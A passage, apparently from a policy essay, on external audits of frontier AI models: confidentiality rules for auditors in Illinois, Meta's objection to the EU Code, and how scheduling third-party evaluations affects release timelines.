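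Leaks worry the companies most directly. Anthropic and others raised concerns in Illinois that led to rules on protecting secrets. Developers there can require auditors to work on company premises and can restrict note-taking. Those rules reduce the risk of leaks but weaken the audit somewhat, since an auditor without notes will find it harder to compare records or defend a disputed finding.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, refused to sign the EU's Code, saying that its overreach would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe. He objected to the Code as a whole, not only to its outside tests. An evaluation of 20 working days would add four weeks to a release if it began after the developer had finished its own tests, and much less if the two ran together. But if they ran together, the developer might still be changing the model, so the evaluator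 would need a few days at the end to repeat its most important tests on the final checkpoint. Repeating them takes fairly little effort with an automated tool.
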